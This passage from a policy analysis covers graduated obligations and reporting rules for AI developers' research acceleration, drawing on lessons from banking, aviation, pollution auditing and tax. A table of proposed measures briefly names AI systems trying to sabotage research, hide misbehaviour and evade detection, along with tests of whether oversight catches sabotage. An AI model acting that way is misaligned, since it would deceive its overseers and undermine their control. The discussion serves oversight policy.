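The committee chose these numbers so that a bank gains nothing from a moderate understatement once the exceptions have accumulated. A bank whose true value at risk is $100 million needs $300 million of capital if it reports honestly. If it reports $80 million and its results follow a normal distribution, its losses will exceed the estimate on about 3% of days, or roughly eight times in 250. Those exceptions raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.75, so the bank again needs $300 million of capital (3.75 × $80 million).

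The multiplier doesn't deter gross understatement, because it stops at 4. A bank that reports $50 million should expect about 31 exceptions, but its requirement is only $200 million. The committee dealt with this by putting a threshold at the end of the graduated scale. Supervisors presume that a model in the red zone is faulty, and they can forbid the bank to use it.

Small increases in the penalty also make sense when the evidence is weak. An accurate model lands in the yellow or red zone about 11% of the time by chance, while a model with twice the intended rate of exceptions stays green about 44% of the time. A large penalty at five exceptions would punish many honest banks, whereas a slightly higher multiplier adds little to the capital they must hold. Some banks have still understated their risk when short of capital, but the test removed much of the reward for doing so.

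An AI regulator could borrow the method by asking developers for forecasts. A developer that reports a pace of 1.4x implies a forecast of how well its models will score in six months. If it has to file that forecast with a range, each later model that scores above the range counts as an exception. A developer that understates its pace and accumulates enough exceptions then faces stricter duties, without anyone having to prove intent.

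The difficulty is that AI developers produce too few observations. A bank supplies 250 daily trading results a year, while OpenAI's recent disclosure of how well its models predict text covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 in 2022. A regulator would need scores from many internal versions, on a fixed set of tests, before a run of exceptions meant much. The filing rule would also have to fix the test dates in advance, because a developer decides when to test a model, whereas a bank can't postpone a day's trading results.

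### Silicon Valley Bank

Graduated duties can fail if a company moves up the scale faster than the duties take effect. In 2018 Congress relaxed the rules for medium-sized American banks, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve and other regulators sorted banks with at least $100 billion in assets into four categories. Category IV, which had the lightest requirements, mostly covered banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets.

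Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021. It had passed $100 billion by the end of 2020, but the rules used a four-quarter average, so it entered Category IV only in June 2021. Transition periods then delayed the new duties. The Federal Reserve's *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that the bank, which failed in March 2023, would not have faced its first supervisory stress test until 2024, three years after it entered Category IV.

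The review blamed the bank's managers first, and criticised supervisors for acting slowly on problems they had already found, so better thresholds might not have saved the bank. But the older, stricter rules would at least have produced a warning. They would have required the bank to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and the review estimated that it would have fallen about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023.

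Regulators knew the bank's size all along, but averaging and transition periods delayed the stricter requirements. Under a similar schedule, obligations would lag behind a developer whose research speed doubles in a year, even if all its reports were true.

### Compute thresholds and limits on perplexity

Most coverage thresholds in American AI laws trigger the full set of obligations as soon as they are crossed. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to a graduated design. It has three tiers, each of which adds duties to those of the tier below, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. The increases between tiers are still large, since licensed outside assessment begins all at once at the top tier.

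A fixed threshold in computing power also corresponds to greater capability as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples in a year, a model that took 1.5 × 10^26 operations can be matched a year later by one that takes 5 × 10^25, which falls below the state laws' threshold. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks such gains make up a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the remark as an argument for a measure OpenAI had just proposed.

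That measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigned to the tokens that actually came next, so a better model scores lower. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.70 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

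On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and argued that developers should use the measure to set shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits" that no developer would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable.

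These limits would rise over time, but they are not graduated obligations, because a developer may keep training right up to a limit and must then stop until the milestone arrives. For a leading developer, that halt would probably cost far more than $100 million.

A developer would understate a model's ability here by reporting a perplexity that is too high, which looks easy. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss (the log of perplexity) an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it for a limit. The Chinese news site Ifeng lists them in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026). One is that a developer could change its training to raise the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost.

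In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of how perplexity can understate a model's capability. A model could be very capable without using the letter Z, but if it gives Z a probability of zero, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice this immediately, but subtler versions are possible, and they think competent auditors would have to read the training code and data to find them. They also note that developers might have honest reasons for some of the same changes, such as a new training objective. They still support the proposal because an imperfect standard can improve.

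Kaplan also objects that perplexity measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and gets feedback. According to Ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

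Kaplan's remaining worry is that developers would respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Like the cancelled investments under the $75 million line, this would be a real change in conduct rather than a false report, but it could leave the public worse off. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much progress would escape a cap on perplexity. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity has risen about half as fast as the ability of the best models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If leading developers' models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from given, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

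Comparing developers is easier. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 910. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their log-perplexities per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score. Larsen and colleagues expect that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test text.

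Kaplan would track loss together with ability after all training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A drafter could tie duties to whichever of several measures is highest. A developer that wanted to look slow would then have to depress all of them. But the highest of several noisy numbers is usually too high, so the schedule should start a little later than it would with one measure.

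### Choosing steps, averaging periods and phase-in

Regulators first have to decide what counts as one unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale of AI ability has equal intervals, as the Celsius scale does. The amount a developer pays therefore depends on which index the rule uses. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on Epoch's own index, and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's measure, which is based on the length of tasks that models can complete. On the slope of $100 million per unit, the first result would cost a developer $90 million and the second $40 million. The rule has to name the index and the comparison period, or developers will choose whichever cost them least.

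Smaller steps in a developer's obligations reduce the largest capability gap it can profitably hide. With the sanction used earlier, a step that costs *H* million dollars makes it profitable to hide a gap of up to √(*H*/500). Splitting one $100 million step into four of $25 million, a quarter of a unit apart, cuts the largest profitable gap from about 0.45 to 0.22. The same blogger, thezvi, expects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a developer whose model technically crosses a risk threshold in a way that seems harmless will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Smaller steps also give developers less reason to dispute a threshold's wording, because less depends on it.

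Some duties can rise continuously, such as a waiting period before release that grows by five days for each 0.1 of acceleration. At $2 million a day, five days gives the $10 million in the table. Audits need steps because a developer can't hire a fraction of an auditor, though audits can become more frequent and broader in scope. If acceleration doubles every year, steps at 1.4x, 2x, 2.8x and 4x arrive about six months apart. Steps spaced 0.1 apart would arrive every four weeks near 2x and every two weeks near 4x, which is too fast for any duty that involves hiring or contracts.

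Even well-spaced steps can be reached in quick succession if progress speeds up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Steps set 0.02 apart would have been reached about every eleven months at the old pace and every seven weeks at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits it used little test text. A schedule must still allow for the possibility that the acceleration is real. One safeguard is a clause that lets the regulator widen or merge steps when two fall within the same quarter, with the combined duties applying at once.

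Averaging smooths out noise, but when a figure is growing, a longer averaging period makes the average lag further behind the current value. The table assumes a developer whose true acceleration doubles in a year and has just reached 2x.

| Averaging period | Reported figure | Delay before the report reaches 2x |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.44x | 5.7 months |
| 6 months | 1.69x | 2.9 months |
| 3 months | 1.84x | 1.5 months |

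The gap between the end of the reporting period and the filing date adds to the delay. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to July 15, a gap that thezvi thought would have been fine a year earlier but now seemed long. A one-month gap would lower the three-month figure from 1.84x to about 1.73x.

Three months is probably the longest averaging period that makes sense at this speed, though a single unusual model can distort the average. As a compromise, the regulator could raise duties when the three-month average rises and lower them only when the twelve-month average falls. This stops a developer from escaping its duties with one slow quarter, but because the duties last longer, it also gives the developer more reason to under-report gains in a high quarter. The regulator can reduce this incentive by lowering duties early when an outside measurement confirms the slowdown.

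A counting rule for slow-growing companies, like the one in French labour law, would be too slow for AI capability gains. In 2015, a French company had to set up a works council only after having 50 employees for 12 months out of the previous three years, and it generally had another year to comply. Under such a rule, a developer that passed 2x and kept doubling every year would be at 4x when the count finished and 8x when the duty took effect.

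The phase-in therefore has to be shorter than the time between steps. If a duty takes longer than that to prepare for, the law can require developers to start preparing one step early. For example, a developer would sign a contract with an auditor at 1.4x, give the auditor access to its records by 2x, and face the first full audit within weeks of crossing 2x. The early contract costs little, so it gives the developer little extra reason to under-report at 1.4x. However, a developer whose pace levels off at 1.7x will have paid for an auditor it didn't need.

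The schedule also needs a rule for what happens above its highest step. Basel's multiplier stops at 4, and supervisors decide what to do beyond that. If an AI schedule ends at 4x without such a rule, the regulator can't impose stronger obligations on a developer at 8x than on one at 4x. Limits on training are even harder to place in the schedule, because research continues during a pause. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers held at a limit would keep discovering better training methods and save them for later, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relays the same concern from Anthropic. Once the limit was raised, a developer could pass through several steps in a single training run. The regulator could reduce the jump by raising the limit in small amounts and requiring the audits for the higher steps before that run begins.

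## Collecting figures that trigger no penalty

Even a well-spaced schedule of graduated obligations places some burden on a developer for each capability increase it reports. Information-only reporting removes that burden because the figures developers must supply do not themselves trigger any restriction or penalty. A developer can still be fined for a false or missing report.

A drafter has four main ways to separate reporting from punishment. The law can have companies report to a body with no enforcement powers, as pilots report their own mistakes to NASA under the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It can bar officials from using the figures in enforcement. It can keep the figures confidential, as the state AI laws do with risk summaries. And it can let the receiving body publish only industry totals, which hide each company's figure. American airlines share flight data under a combination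 of these protections.

### Flight data from American airlines

Airliners record digital data throughout every flight. In a Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) program, an airline collects this data from routine flights and looks for warning signs, such as descents that are too fast. It can then change its training or procedures before an accident.

The same recordings could show that a pilot broke a rule. Airlines and pilots' associations told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that they would stop taking part unless a regulation limited the agency's use of the data. The FAA's first draft, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2000), would have let it base new safety rules and remedial action against airlines on pooled data. Most commenters objected strongly to remedial action, and the agency dropped it. The FAA's final rule, *Flight Operational Quality Assurance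 Program* (2001), bars the agency from using the data in any enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

To get this protection, an airline needs FAA approval for a plan that covers what it will record, how it will correct problems, and how it will report both to the agency. The airline keeps the recordings of individual flights and gives the FAA only statistics drawn from many flights, such as the average maximum rate of descent on approach, broken down by aircraft type and airport. The FAA lets each airline choose what to measure, because airlines warned that a prescribed list would discourage them from looking into new problems.

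The protection has limits besides the exception for criminal and deliberate acts. If the statistics point to steep approaches at one airport, the FAA can send inspectors there and penalize an airline for what they see. It can also withdraw its approval from an airline that ignores a hazard in its own data or keeps breaking rules after a warning. Withdrawal removes the protection only from data the airline collects afterwards.

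Twelve airlines had FOQA programs in 2001. Since 2007 the FAA has combined their data with pilots' reports and other records in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs a research center for the FAA, keeps the airlines' data confidential and calculates the totals. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by September 2020 the program had data from 41 airlines, which accounted for 99% of air carrier operations by the FAA's count (DOT OIG 2021). The U.S. Code limits disclosure of FOQA data, and a separate FAA order, *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), protects what airlines send to the agency.

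The pooled data led to specific changes. In 2009, after an analysis of cockpit terrain warnings, a joint government and industry safety team adopted three measures to stop pilots from flying into the ground, according to ASIAS. A year later, airlines could compare their safety figures with an anonymous industry norm. In 2014 the team adopted its first measures based entirely on such data, without waiting for an accident. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* counts seven measures derived from the data, the newest of which mostly aim to reduce collision-avoidance alerts. These examples show that officials can use data even when they may not punish anyone with it, though they don't measure how many accidents the program prevented.

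A drafter should be careful about expecting the same cooperation from AI developers. An airline wants to know about steep approaches because a crash would be a disaster for the airline too. AI developers mostly want their research to go faster, so they welcome a high acceleration figure except when a regulator will see it.

### The Toxics Release Inventory

The US Toxics Release Inventory also attaches no penalty to a high figure. Industrial plants report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. A plant that reports a large release still risks bad publicity, even if the release was legal.

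*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) checked plants' emissions reports against readings from the EPA's own air monitors. Plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops in the concentration of the chemicals.

The study also applied Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The digit 1 comes first about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5%. People who make up figures tend to miss this pattern. Where the monitor readings had more low first digits than high ones, the plants' reports should have shown the same pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and de Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of these two heavily regulated chemicals.

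Neither test proves that plants lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from sources that don't report to the inventory, and careless estimates can also distort first digits. Reports across the whole inventory do fit Benford's law, which counts against widespread manipulation. The lead figures also became more accurate over time, which Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) treat as a puzzle in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*.

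Still, the inventory suggests that removing legal penalties doesn't guarantee accurate figures if publicity can hurt the company. The comparison with FOQA doesn't show how much of the difference comes from confidentiality, because a flight recorder measures a descent directly while a plant often has to estimate its emissions. Measuring AI research acceleration is much more like estimating emissions than recording a descent.

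An AI regulator could not use the first-digit test, because Benford's law needs many numbers spread over a wide range. Five developers filing quarterly would produce only 20 figures a year, nearly all between 1x and 4x.

### Fourteen measures of research automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and what follows from it. They recommend that governments develop confidential reporting systems, possibly limited to industry totals, and name four measures as promising candidates.

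| Measure | What the company would report | Commercial sensitivity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers on how far AI shaped choices such as launching a training run | High | Researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations |
| AI subversion incidents | Number and severity of attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Moderate to high | AI systems may evade detection |
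| Distribution of computing use | Computing power spent on training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | High | Companies may sort the same work into different categories |
| Capital share of research spending | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Moderate | Bigger training runs or dearer chips also raise it |

The other ten vary just as much in sensitivity. Chan and colleagues rate two as low: AI's scores on research tasks, and staff surveys about productivity. Five are low to moderate: comparisons of AI with human researchers, tests of whether oversight would catch sabotage, tests for misaligned behaviour, gains in computing efficiency, and records of how researchers spend their time. The remaining three are moderate to high: defects in AI-generated work, the number and performance of researchers, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval.

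The two spending measures are the hardest to distort, because companies already track computing and research costs closely for budgeting and tax. A developer that wanted to understate its use of internal AI agents would have to contradict its own computing records. But neither measure gives an acceleration figure. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on everything else in its research budget, a capital share of 75%. If its computing bill doubles the next year and nothing else changes, the share rises to 86%. The extra computing power may have gone to AI agents that do research, or to a single larger training run. The breakdown of computing use would help to distinguish between the two.

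Computing efficiency is more useful for tracking acceleration itself. It measures how much less computing power a developer needs each year to reach the same test score. If the requirement halves in one year and falls by three quarters in the next, efficiency is improving twice as fast in the second year, because a fall of three quarters is two halvings. AI may account for only part of the change. Chan and colleagues leave this measure off their list for governments, but a drafter who wants to track acceleration should probably add it. They think that reporting it as an industry total would make it even less sensitive.

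A reporting rule should not automatically penalize high figures. For example, a developer that improves its monitoring will catch more sabotage attempts and report more incidents, even if its models behave no worse than before. A penalty for each incident would give developers a reason to monitor less.

These measures can miss a sudden change because many of them record automation that has already happened. If AI took over the last human task holding research back, progress could speed up sharply while the reported figures barely moved.

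### Compulsory secrecy or voluntary publication

In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes making the reports compulsory and mostly secret. Developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year would file figures on research automation every quarter. They would also report any material change within four business days. The proposal is based on the financial reporting that American securities law requires of public companies.

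The filings would rely on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous AI work and the share of AI outputs that a person examines. Developers' own estimates would only supplement these. Apart from an annual government report of combined figures, the public would see only summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements but never for truthful disclosure alone.

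IFP disagrees on both points. It generally prefers public disclosure but does not want the law to require it for research-automation figures. Legal duties would cover risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. IFP considers the commercial risk manageable because most leading developers in the United States and China probably already know the industry-level technical facts. It thinks each company's own automation figures matter so much to the public that the company should disclose them anyway, except for some details of new breakthroughs.

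The ambitious list of what companies should publish includes how quickly each company's models are improving and how much each cause contributes to that improvement. These figures are closer to AI research acceleration than anything in the four measures Chan and colleagues suggest for governments.

Publication would let outside researchers check a developer's figures against one another, which confidential filings don't allow. But if publication is voluntary, a developer can leave out an awkward figure without saying anything false, so there is nothing to punish. Compulsory filing is therefore the better starting point for a regulator worried about understatement, and the public can still get the combined figures.

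Combined figures protect companies poorly in such a small industry. Suppose the average acceleration of five developers rises from 1.5x to 1.7x in a quarter. If four of them have publicly shown no change, anyone can multiply the 0.2x rise by five and work out that the fifth developer's figure rose by 1.0x. Rounding the average to the nearest half would hide this jump, but also a real change in the industry's pace. The FAA's program rarely has this problem because 41 airlines contribute to it.

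### The ratchet effect

A government can't easily promise never to act on what it learns. Even if this year's figure triggers no penalty, officials may use it to write next year's rules. This creates a ratchet effect, the tendency to hide good performance because it will lead to stricter demands later. In the Soviet Union, a factory manager who beat the production target could expect a higher one the following year, so managers learned not to beat it by much.

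In AI reporting, the ratchet effect brings back the cost that information-only reporting was supposed to remove. Suppose a future duty would cost a developer $100 million a year for three years, and reporting an honest high figure raises the chance of that duty from 20% to 50%. Reporting the figure then has an expected cost of 0.3 × $300 million, or $90 million. This exceeds the $60 million expected sanction in the report's first example, so the developer gains by understating its speed even though its report triggers no penalty.

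Pooling the figures reduces this incentive. If officials see only the average of five developers' figures, a change in one developer's figure has a fifth of the effect on what they see. Its effect on the chance of new rules might fall from 30 percentage points to 6, and the expected cost of reporting honestly might fall to $18 million. But pooling can also make false reports harder to catch. If investigators never see individual filings and the chance of discovery and proof falls from 0.2 to 0.05, the expected sanction drops from $60 million to $15 million, and understating pays again. The body that holds the individual figures therefore needs the power to check them, even if it cannot punish a developer for reporting a high one.

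ARI's plan would create a ratchet in two places. First, findings from the filings can lead to tighter reporting duties, be used to judge whether a developer followed its own safety framework, and influence the next set of federal standards. Second, those standards can never fall below a level already set, and if a developer demonstrates a stronger safety measure, the government may respond by demanding more in the next cycle. Developers would then have a reason to hide good safety work as well as fast research. The promise not to penalize truthful disclosure "alone" is accurate, but a developer's lawyers would notice that "alone" leaves room for these other consequences.

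The FAA handled this problem by promising only that it would not use an airline's data against that airline. It told airlines that it would use their combined data to help write future rules and decide where to send inspectors. Airlines could accept this, partly because a new rule would also bind their competitors. A leading AI developer might be less willing to, since a rule that starts at 2x could bind it a year before it binds anyone else.

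### The June 2026 export-control order

Events in June 2026 showed how limited a government's assurances can be. An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, and ARI notes that the administration regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria.

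Any developer asked to file an acceleration figure can see from the withdrawal order that an assurance in one document does not stop officials from using a power from another, even though the order wasn't a penalty for reporting a high figure. Developers also know little about how the government uses what they share. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

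A promise by a single agency would not pass this test. The FOQA rule binds only the head of the FAA. If an AI reporting law bound only the office that receives the filings, export-control officials elsewhere in the Commerce Department could read a high figure and act on it. An executive order is even weaker, because a president can revoke it at any time.

A statute that bars every federal agency from using the filings against the developer would work better. However, officials could still read a high figure, test the model and rely on the test results, much as the FAA uses trends to direct its inspectors. Congress could prevent this by making the government prove that its evidence came from an independent source, as American prosecutors already must when they charge a witness who testified under immunity. But Congress is unlikely to do so where officials see a threat to national security.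 Even the AI Incident Reporting Act, which has the strictest limits on official use of any current bill, makes an exception for such threats.

Fast court review may therefore protect developers more than a broader promise would. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and a developer that wins its case a year later can't recover that time. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. For an order issued on June 12, the government would have had to go to court by June 15. The order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period.

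The surest protection is to keep company figures out of the government's hands, since officials can't act on figures they haven't seen. An outside custodian like MITRE could hold the filings, check them and give the government only the totals. Congress could later change the law and demand the originals, so the statute should copy the FAA's rule on withdrawal and keep old filings protected even if new ones lose protection. Developers might still doubt that a future Congress would honor that protection.

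Drafters can still make a fairly narrow promise that has some chance of lasting, which is that no agency may impose a fine, a restriction or a company-specific duty because of a figure in a filing. The government would openly keep its power to make general rules, and to act on a severe danger when it has other evidence and a judge agrees. This wouldn't remove the ratchet effect, but developers would know which consequences to expect.

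### Figures that nobody acts on

A use restriction strict enough to satisfy every developer might leave the government with data it cannot use. Aviation has a recent example of safety data that was not used in time. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport but had not analyzed it sufficiently or acted in time (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

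The board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), says in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that pilots filed 85 reports about close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024, through just one of several reporting programs. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 contained 348 encounters within 500 feet. Another FAA system, designed to spot risky encounters automatically, produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, because they looked mainly at whether anyone had broken a rule.

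The FAA could have moved the helicopter route at any time, so this failure was not caused by a bar on enforcement. Six weeks after the crash, the agency removed the dangerous section from its charts. Others who might have acted lacked the data. The airline could not see the radar records, and helicopter operators mostly didn't know they were setting off collision alerts in airliners. One operator changed its procedures once it found out. Homendy relays the board's recommendation that the FAA create a public database of close encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in each encounter.

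The DOT inspector general had found a milder version of the same problem in 2021. Nearly the whole industry was sharing data by then, but the FAA still did not give its safety inspectors the national trends that could have improved their work.

An AI reporting law should therefore require a named official to review each quarter's figures and record a decision within, say, 30 days. Many useful decisions place no burden on the reporting developer. If the industry's average acceleration rose from 1.5x to 2x in a quarter, the government could review its safety standards more often, hire more technical staff, or speed up the defences that IFP wants it to fund against cyberattacks and biological threats. Collecting the figures is worthwhile if officials can and do take steps like these, but if they can only respond by restricting the developer, a promise not to do so makes the reports close to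 useless.

Early figures also give the regulator a history to compare with later ones. A developer that reports 1.8x for a year, and then 1.4x in the first quarter that obligations apply, will have to explain the drop. Developers can foresee this and may report low figures from the start. The regulator can make such underreporting harder by first collecting computing records and test scores, which developers already produce for their own use, and asking for an acceleration estimate only after settling on a common method.

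## Who should measure: evidence from pollution, tax and aircraft certification

A developer that uses a common method to calculate acceleration from its own records can still choose the inputs. A regulator can limit that choice by having an independent measurer, a body other than the developer, produce or check the reported figure. The drafter must then make four decisions.

1. Who selects the measurer? A developer with several to choose from will tend to prefer the one most likely to give a low figure.
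2. Who pays? A measurer that lives on the developer's fees has a reason to please it, whoever made the original choice.
3. Who sees the raw data? A measurer that gets only the developer's summaries can check the arithmetic, but can't tell what the developer left out.
4. Who checks the measurer? If nobody ever repeats its measurements, a regulator can't distinguish a careless or compromised measurer from a good one.

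The FRONTIER Act would let developers hire their own verifiers, and the threat of losing a federal license may not be enough to keep those verifiers honest. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year, $5 million of it from one developer. If it would lose that developer by honestly reporting a high figure, and lose its license and all its income if caught reporting a false one, it gains by under-reporting whenever the chance of being caught is below 25%.

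### Auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have hired their own pollution auditors since 1996, when the state's High Court ordered yearly audits of plants likely to pollute heavily. As safeguards, the court limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, required audit teams to be recertified every two years, and let the regulator strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports. Even so, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

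In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for a four-part package of reforms and left the other 240 under the old rules.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
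- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Their colleges could not audit these plants, so they had no customers to lose.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

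Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported airborne particles at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for 73% of these plants, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. They found 59% of the plants above the limit, compared with 7% in the auditors' reports. Researchers needed a second measurement to show that the bunching came from false reports, as they did with French companies at 49 employees.

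The table covers all pollutants. Its first two rows give the percentage-point gap between the share of readings that auditors put in a category and the share that the engineers found there.

| Outcome | Old rules | Reformed rules | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess readings just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 27 points | 8.5 points | Down 69% |
| Excess readings anywhere below the limit | 29 points | 5 points | Down 81% |
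| Actual pollution about six months after the last audits | | | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

The fall in pollution came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. A slightly dirty plant therefore risked little by reporting honestly and had little reason to clean up. The average fall also depends somewhat on extreme readings, and shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the highest 1% are capped.

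### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment shows that the package made auditors more honest, but not how much each part contributed, because every plant in the reformed group got all the parts. There is weaker evidence about two of the parts individually.

There is better evidence that the accuracy bonus worked. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling gradually during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. Plants under the old rules showed no such jump. But the researchers didn't randomize when the bonus started, so something else that changed at the new year could have contributed. Auditors at the reformed plants had also reported higher pollution from the beginning, before there was a bonus, so the other parts of the reform must have had some effect on their own.

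The evidence for repeat visits is more tentative. Auditors working under the old rules became more accurate if a client's readings had recently been repeated, presumably because they realized it could happen again.

A more useful result for AI is that the reform didn't require better auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly for the plants assigned to them than for the plants that hired them. An AI regulator with only a handful of competent evaluators to choose from can still improve their incentives.

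Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, an auditor could invent readings and keep the higher pay as profit. Even with repeat visits, auditors who were not assigned would compete for clients, and a reputation for leniency would still win business. Assigned auditors paid the old price could not have covered the cost of the work. The experiment did not test this argument, but a drafter who copies only the cheapest part can't cite the experiment as support.

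About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, and good auditors can't help with those plants unless the law also punishes refusal to take part. The two-year trial was also too short to show whether the engineers would eventually have colluded with the auditors. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms to assign, and their staff could audit a plant in three day-long visits, whereas an AI evaluator may need months to learn a developer's systems. For work like that, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning the auditor for longer than a year.

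The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cleaning up. They tentatively put the benefit at $7,300.

### Income that someone else reports

In Denmark, employers report wages and banks report interest directly to the tax agency. Only the taxpayer reports some other income, such as self-employment earnings. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, used this difference to study evasion. They drew a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, and the tax agency thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and left the rest unaudited.

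The auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, and substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. Evasion was modest overall because third parties report most Danish income. Most Danes seem to be unable to cheat, rather than unwilling. A wage earner who declares too little contradicts a figure that the tax agency already has, so the chance of discovery and proof (*p*) is close to one.

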